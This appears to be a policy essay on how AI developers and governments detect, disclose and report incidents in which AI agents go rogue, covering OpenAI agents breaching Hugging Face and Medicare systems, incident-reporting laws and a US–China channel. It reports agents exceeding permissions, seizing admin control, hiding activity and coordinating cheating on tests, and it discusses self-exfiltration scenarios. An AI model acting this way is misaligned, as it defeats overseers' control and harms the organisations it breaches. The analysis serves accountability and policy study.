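Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion in the week of 13 July and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July, four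 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The May signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but the decision to resume testing is harder to excuse because responders had just confirmed a serious compromise.

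On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. This suggests it did not yet suspect its own agents. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and by 20 July the two companies had matched evidence from their separate inquiries. OpenAI told Hugging Face its findings that day and told the public on 21 July.

The delay between the attack and OpenAI's statement was therefore mainly a failure to detect. OpenAI published its connection to the attack a day after discovering it. That speed is weaker evidence of candour than it would otherwise be, because OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

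OpenAI (2026) first said publicly that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI did not describe the earlier warning signs until August.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

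The report gives strong evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew. The investigators spent six days on the premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates, and its own investigation process was out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

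METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. WHO depended on China in much the same way in January 2020.

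METR's report cannot confirm when OpenAI recognised the attack. The account of the timing comes almost entirely from OpenAI, although the July call to Hugging Face partly supports it.

### The Medicare files

On 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending got into non-public files on the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's notice reached the Australian government 83 days later, on 10 September Australian time. People often give the delay as 84 days because they count from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the notice.

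Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November make it possible to split that delay into two parts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to learn of the incident, and at least 29 more to tell the agency that runs Medicare.

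The first period looks like a failure to detect, but the cause of the second is less clear. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the organisations affected. He apologised and said OpenAI should have told them much sooner, even with partial information.

His explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs at the time and needed to know whether the agent had seen patients' records. (It found no evidence that the agent had.) But the public documents do not show what OpenAI did about the case between 12 August and 10 September, so it is unclear whether the company was investigating slowly or had decided to wait.

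OpenAI eventually reported a breach that nobody else had noticed. Kwon agreed that the Australian authorities might never have discovered it otherwise, so OpenAI probably did not intend to hide it permanently. Other pressures may have affected the timing. OpenAI's email arrived six days after Reuters exposed the German wiki case, although there is no evidence that the story prompted it.

OpenAI also sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and took the statistics website offline. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email was sent. That day a ministerial adviser suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute, because "we will get asked when they were advised".

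The Australian government was also slow to tell the public. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote in an email that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach less than two weeks before the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The announcement therefore came at least 13 days after the email.

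The agency spent some of that time checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, and an early announcement might have drawn attention to a weakness it had not fully repaired. But officials were also thinking about media coverage, even though they rated the incident as low impact. The government was the victim, so it had much less to be embarrassed about than a government whose own laboratory had lost control of an AI system.

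### The German wiki

The strongest evidence of a choice not to disclose an incident concerns DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone could edit. From May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests. Outside researchers found the activity in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

Reuters published their findings on 4 September. Its story, which NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigations. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

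The researchers also found signs in the site's records that OpenAI knew about the agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The records fit that explanation, but they do not show who visited the site or what the visitors told their managers.

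OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, and did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the episode. The company later explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. "Misalignment" is the industry's word for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended.

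That explanation implies that OpenAI had judged disclosure unnecessary. The company had a case for treating the wiki differently from Hugging Face, because anyone could edit the wiki and the agents did not need to break in. But the agents were using somebody else's website without permission to coordinate cheating, and a similar message board had preceded the July attack. Outsiders trying to judge whether that attack was a one-off would have wanted to know about the wiki.

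This account calls for caution, partly because the claim that executives kept the incident quiet rests on unnamed sources. The European Commission also would not say when it received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki. OpenAI may have filed it before 4 September, telling a regulator while keeping the public uninformed, or afterwards, in which case the press had forced both disclosures.

Representative Pat Ryan said that he and another member of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI may have regarded the wiki as a different kind of event, but it could have said so in reply.

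### Anthropic, Google and the older cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic failing to detect the breaches until another company's incident gave it a reason to look. Ubiratã Online's *OpenAI admite que resposta a invasão de sites do governo Australian* reports that Anthropic told the October hearing it had reviewed "hundreds of millions" of transcripts because of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the dates of the tests and the announcement do not show when its staff first knew, because the gap would be the same if they had found the breaches earlier and said nothing for weeks.

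Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had had an incident in May. Google did not come forward first, which makes it more plausible that it chose not to disclose the incident, but it could also have learned of the incident from a reporter's questions. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late.

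Late discovery can also delay reporting, as OpenAI's older cases suggest. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. In the oldest case, a model uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of the cases, and its description of one discovered on 25 May appears to match this one. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and another 114 days to publish the case. It discovered two other cases on 9 July and 9 August, and published them 69 and 38 days later.

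OpenAI gave a largely administrative explanation for the delays. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as saying it "often waited" until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a new model's documentation. OpenAI already knew of the behaviour, so the delays were choices about when to publish. They are weaker evidence that it intended to hide the behaviour, because it had published similar findings before.

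OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on the same day as the six reports, lets any employee flag a case and says OpenAI may publish it before fixing the problem. An Australian ministerial adviser, citing news coverage, said the promised times were six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Senior technical staff still decide what to publish. The framework is voluntary, so it would help least in a case like the wiki, where the company had decided the incident did not need disclosing.

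Faster detection may already have shortened one delay. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI had warned the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another breach the week before, according to Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test uses the internet unexpectedly. The claim comes from OpenAI and concerns a single case, but it is consistent with the Medicare timeline, in which up to 54 of the 83 days passed before the company knew about the breach.

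## Who must report a dangerous AI incident today, and to whom?

A warning about a rogue AI would have to go from the developer to its own government, and from that government to others. Outbreak reports take a similar route, from hospitals to a ministry and from the ministry to WHO. Several governments have now written rules for reports from developers. For warnings between governments, there is little more than an agreement between the United States and China to set up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

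### What developers must tell their governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) adds reporting deadlines that the AI Act lacks.

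| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
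| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | AI Office | None of its own |

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

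1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
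4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. Suppose that an AI agent at a Californian company copies its own weights to a rented server abroad and keeps running there. Nobody is hurt, but the company cannot shut the copy down. By any ordinary standard, this is a rogue AI. The company probably has 15 days to report it if the agent fooled the company's monitoring to escape, but could argue that it has nothing to report if the agent simply used a password that nobody had cancelled.

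The July attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. It injured nobody, but some of the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The duty to report it under the fourth heading would depend on whether OpenAI's cybersecurity test was "designed to elicit" that deception, and on how much the attack revealed about catastrophic risk. Lawyers could still be disputing both points after the 15-day reporting deadline had passed.

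California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let both developers and members of the public report incidents. It also protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Neither Jiang Yanyong nor Ali Mohamed Zaki had such protection. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to.

The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spent more than $500,000 a day searching its records after the July attack, so California's maximum fine for one violation would have covered less than two days of that search.

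New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that is still investigating can therefore say the 72 hours have not begun, much as a government can prolong its assessment of an outbreak. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report stolen model weights, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. The final version largely follows California's narrower definitions.

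The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The code expressly counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have to report the agent on the rented server to Brussels within five days, whether or not it had deceived anyone.

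OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The Act still binds Meta, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that a company uses internally and has never put on the European market.

### China and the US federal government

China has the shortest deadlines, but they were written for cyber incidents. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures, in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The operator of the affected network must make the report, so if a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the intrusion but the developer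 might not.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also require providers to report illegal content after they remove it. Neither set of rules lists loss of control over an AI system as an event to report.

The United States has no general federal reporting duty either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two bills that were before Congress in late November. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company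 offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove existing duties. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, circulated a summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed.

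### Eight questions for an AI incident

None of these laws asks whether other countries need a warning. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a flowchart for that decision and ran ten incidents through it. Like the decision instrument for outbreaks, it takes an official through a series of questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
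3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leave the developer's systems without permission, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of one to five?
6. Does containing the incident require more than one country?
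7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident is classed as "escalate" (countries must coordinate a response), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response). A yes to the third question leads straight to "escalate", even if no harm has followed. Gomez and colleagues modelled this rule on the diseases that a state must always notify to WHO. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a plainer summary by Gomez and Machado, explains that there is little time to intervene in such cases and that no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

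| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage that used an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; deliberate seeding of AI training data with disinformation |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that turned on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a developer's alleged failure to warn about a violent user |

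The closest case to a rogue AI is the agent that researched the software maintainer and publicly attacked him after he rejected a change it had proposed. "Alert" seems a fair result for an incident with one victim and no lasting damage. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The third question, whether a developer has lost control, is hard to answer when no developer has claimed the agent.

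The military case concerned Lavender and The Gospel, systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets. The flowchart excluded it at the second question. Gomez and colleagues take their exclusions from existing law, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. On that basis, a rogue AI in a defence laboratory would be excluded before anyone assessed how dangerous it was. The 2005 Regulations are broader because they require states to share information about an unusual health event whatever its origin.

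The first question also has a weakness. The flowchart excluded the ricin plot partly because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had attacked it, but a victim with less expertise might see only an ordinary break-in. Health officials can notify WHO of an outbreak without knowing its cause. An AI reporting rule that requires proof of AI involvement would miss incidents whose cause is still unknown. Gomez and colleagues partly address this by letting officials record how confident they are about the cause, but that did not change the result for the ricin plot.

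### Triggers that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues used the exercise to look for weaknesses in the laws. Their most important finding for rogue AI is that both the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require harm before a developer has to report anything. In SB 53, they found only the trigger for deceptive models to work without confirmed harm. (For stolen weights they cite a parallel definition in the Act's whistleblower provisions, which counts damage to property as well as death and injury.)

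The people who see an AI incident happen seldom see the harm it causes. A developer can detect that its model's weights have left its systems, but any damage happens later, on someone else's computers. A hospital that suffers the damage does not know that weights went missing months before. The developer also has the least reason to report. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory, and that some events should be enough by themselves to require a report when there is little time to act and severe, irreversible harm is likely.

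A rule of this kind will produce false alarms, for example when weights leave a company's systems through a mistake that an engineer corrects in an hour. The health rules have the same drawback but tolerate it for the sake of early warning. A false alarm does more harm to a developer if the press or its competitors learn of the report, so the case for an early trigger is stronger where reports stay confidential at first. The code of practice already has a partial version of such a trigger in its five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches, although a company can avoid that rule by not signing the code.

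The laws also tend to judge incidents one at a time. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply to a single incident, and Gomez and colleagues found no provision for adding related incidents together. In contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause when they decide whether to report. Most of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents were minor on their own, but several shared a cause, which was that agents broke rules to complete a task. A rule requiring related incidents to be combined might have alerted a regulator to that pattern sooner.

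Ten incidents cannot show how often the laws would miss a dangerous event. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover particular kinds of risk, and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. No independent panel had decided beforehand which incidents deserved an international response, so there were no independent judgments to compare with the flowchart's results. Some results also depended on interpretation. The paper reports that the deepfake and psychological-harm cases passed the severity test once their many small harms were combined, although neither reached the required fourth level in any single category of harm.

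The test covers the law as of April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its ten incidents involved an AI that people could not stop. The finding about confirmed harm is more reliable than the results for individual cases because anyone can check it against the text of the laws.

### From a proposal to a channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent had just met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, four days before President Xi Jinping's talks at the White House. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

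The White House announced on 25 September that the US and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The Chinese government published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they are almost identical. Each gives the channel one sentence. The American text says "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

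The proposed notification mechanism had become a communication channel. This may be no more than diplomatic drafting, but a notification mechanism suggests that certain events lead to a notice, whereas a channel is something either side may use. Neither text obliges anyone to use it.

Both texts also set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could provide another route for a warning about a military AI system, but the published summary does not connect it with AI.

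In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, which is closer to his original proposal. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He presented the talks as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

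Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account the next day, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not say how the incident channel would work. No written statement after the talks included even the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

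On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. As of late November, neither government appears to have published terms for the channel.

### What counts, who answers and by when

Before the Shenzhen summit, investment fund founder Stephen Wu raised two of the open questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line.

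Specialists who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA gave different answers to the first question. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI.

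The choice of trigger would decide whether any warnings were sent through the channel. Triolo's would have called for a warning about an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare files if the files had been Chinese, but Chan's would not, because the agent did no known damage. Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but the warning would come only after the harm, a weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in existing law.

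Nobody has publicly said who would answer a message sent over the AI channel. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo expected that answering would require dedicated technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. The International Health Regulations settled this question by requiring each country to have a National IHR Focal Point. The AI channel needs something similar, because a message about an agent's behaviour is of little use to a duty officer who cannot judge whether it is serious.

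There is no deadline either. Triolo pointed out that a government would have nothing to pass on through the channel until it had a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents.

Suppose a Californian developer's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company but injures nobody. The developer may have no duty to report this under SB 53. If it does, it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may then tell the federal government, which may tell the Chinese government. The power company, meanwhile, might have one hour to report the intrusion to the Chinese authorities. The Chinese government would then know about the intrusion for days or weeks before anyone in the US government could explain it.

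If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times. The channel could help even without a duty to volunteer news, because the injured side could use it to ask. But the other government could answer honestly only if its own developers had told it what happened.

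The channel also has to work between rivals. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, but a useful warning may have to describe what a model can do and how it escaped. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the relationship allows.

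### Extending the duty to other countries

A rogue AI that copied itself abroad could reach dozens of countries, so a direct line between two governments would leave most affected governments uninformed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the US proposal "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Gomez and colleagues already assume a wider group, since in their flowchart they ask whether containment needs international coordination, without naming any countries.

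A network of this kind could borrow the 24-hour and 48-hour limits in the health rules, so governments would have to give one another a first warning of a serious AI incident within one or two days. They would seldom get the information in time under existing domestic rules. Of the American and European rules, only California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the EU code's two-day rule for critical infrastructure are fast enough.

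The starting point of the deadline therefore matters as much as its length. If a government had 48 hours from when the developer told it about an incident, other countries could wait as long as 17 days after a Californian company discovered the incident. Under the EU code, they could wait seven days to hear about a cybersecurity breach. Under New York's law, they could wait five days plus the time the company took to determine that an incident had occurred. Starting the 48 hours when the developer discovers the incident would prevent these delays, but the developer would then have to report within hours, before it understood what had gone wrong.

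A first notice on that timetable could be limited to a few facts, such as which model was involved, which networks it had entered and whether it was still running. Details that might help a competitor or an attacker could be sent later or omitted. OpenAI has conceded that it should have sent its warnings sooner, even with partial information, and the same reasoning applies to warnings between governments.

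Gomez and colleagues also draw on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect. The duty begins when radiation may cross a border in significant amounts, before it has harmed anyone there. Most AI laws lack such an early trigger. But the convention makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement between military rivals would probably contain a similar exception.

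A binding network looks unlikely soon. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chan told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Promising to send a short warning would commit governments to much less than a treaty that limits what they may build, but the United States would still have to agree. Several of the largest developers are based there, and the federal government does not yet require them to report to it.

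## Could a duty to notify overcome the urge to hide a rogue AI?

A government whose laboratory has lost control of an AI faces much the same choice as a government with an undisclosed outbreak. Reporting is the better choice when L − A, the loss from disclosure minus the aid that a report brings, is smaller than p(L + S) + G, the expected loss from hiding. No government has publicly faced this choice over a rogue AI, so any estimate of the five quantities must be inferred from outbreaks and from the smaller AI incidents of 2026.

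### The inequality for a lost AI

In an outbreak, the loss from disclosure (L) is mostly trade and travel. With a rogue AI, L also includes lost advantage over rivals, because the government may have to stop work on the model while its rivals continue. Disclosure can also expose secrets. The government may have to describe what the model can do for the warning to be useful, and if a copy is running abroad, a foreign government will learn where to find it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, so both would probably weigh these losses heavily.

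The harm at home (G) depends on how much a warning would help. Let H be the harm to the state if nobody contains the AI, q the chance that a secret effort to contain it fails, and r the chance that an effort with foreign help fails. Then:

G = (q − r)H

Estimates of H vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports warnings from Anthropic researchers that rogue versions of a future, far more capable AI could destroy humanity. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, expects that the worst cases could kill at least thousands of people within months, and calls loss of control a more speculative threat than human misuse of AI. Nobody can yet check either forecast.

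With invented figures of L = 2,000, A = 50, S = 100 and H = 100,000, L − A is 1,950. If G is larger than 1,950, reporting is the better choice even when discovery is impossible.

| What officials think a warning would do (all figures invented) | Cut in the chance of failure, q − r | G | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.1 points | 100 | 88% |
| A little | 1 point | 1,000 | 45% |
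| Somewhat more | 2 points | 2,000 | Pays at any p |
| A lot | 5 points | 5,000 | Pays at any p |

A government therefore has reason to report if it believes a warning would lower the chance of disaster by about two percentage points or more. Governments have rarely had such a strong reason to report an outbreak. Peru's trade losses in 1991, for example, far exceeded its losses in health and productivity from cholera.

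But officials could underestimate G for two opposite reasons. If they expect to contain the AI quietly, they put q near zero and think a warning would prevent little. If they think nobody can contain it, they put both q and r near one and again see little use in a warning.

Overconfidence is the better documented of these errors. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test that had set off an alarm, and they resumed testing in July, four days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. They misjudged the system even though they knew more about it than any minister would.

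The closest precedent in the history of disease outbreaks is a laboratory leak in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people within six weeks, by the count that Ortega cites. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so officials could expect the deaths to stop without foreign help, which made G low. L was high because the truth would have exposed a banned weapons programme, so the inequality predicts that the government would stay silent.

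### Why a state might warn others

An outbreak usually begins where the government's own doctors can treat it. But if an AI has copied itself to servers abroad, its home government cannot shut those servers down itself, and the quickest way to switch the AI off may be to ask the government that can. Meanwhile, the copy could attack targets anywhere, including in the country it came from. A government that believes the danger is real therefore has a selfish reason to send a warning.

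The United States and China could also each have to give a warning or need to receive one. By contrast, the European powers that designed the old sanitary agreements expected other countries to do most of the reporting. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the US company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. A paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

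Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American developers. If it isn't, the United States would send most of the warnings at first and China would receive them. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

Victims may find out anyway, as Hugging Face did in July. An AI leaves no traces outside its laboratory if it stays there, but each time it breaks into other people's computers, p rises.

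A warning can prevent a war, and this is the argument for notification that draws least on public health. Alpert writes in *US v China* that the intrusion into Australian government servers raised the prospect of hostile acts that no political decision had set in motion. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from American and Chinese specialists that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, so there may be little time to explain an accident.

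A warning is useful as evidence only if a real attacker would be unlikely to send it. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 70%. It asks its rival, which denies any attack. If guilty governments deny it 90% of the time and innocent ones 95%, the chance of an attack falls only to 69%.

Now suppose that the rival had sent a warning before anyone noticed the intruder, and had explained how to find and stop it. An attacker would seldom ruin its own operation this way. If such warnings follow 60% of accidents and 5% of attacks, a warning lowers the chance of an attack from 70% to 16%. If no warning comes, the chance rises to 85%, so silence also becomes more suspicious. These percentages are invented, but they show why an early warning that helps the victim is far more convincing than a later denial. They also suggest that a duty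 to notify would raise S, the penalty for hiding, without any court or fine.

Washington and Moscow have used a direct line for a similar purpose since 1963. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts that the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, Washington told Moscow that the aircraft it was sending were going to help the ship. The two governments extended a related system to cyber crises in 2013. This history is some evidence that rivals will explain a visible military move, but weaker evidence that they will volunteer an embarrassing accident.

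Some specialists doubt that an unexplained attack would lead to war. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who thinks the United States is unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state cyberattack on infrastructure, and that any retaliation would probably be limited. The newsletter objects that this assumes a careful president. Joshi's point weakens the case for warning about a power cut more than the case for warning about nuclear command systems, where a government may have no time to be careful.

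### Why it might stay silent

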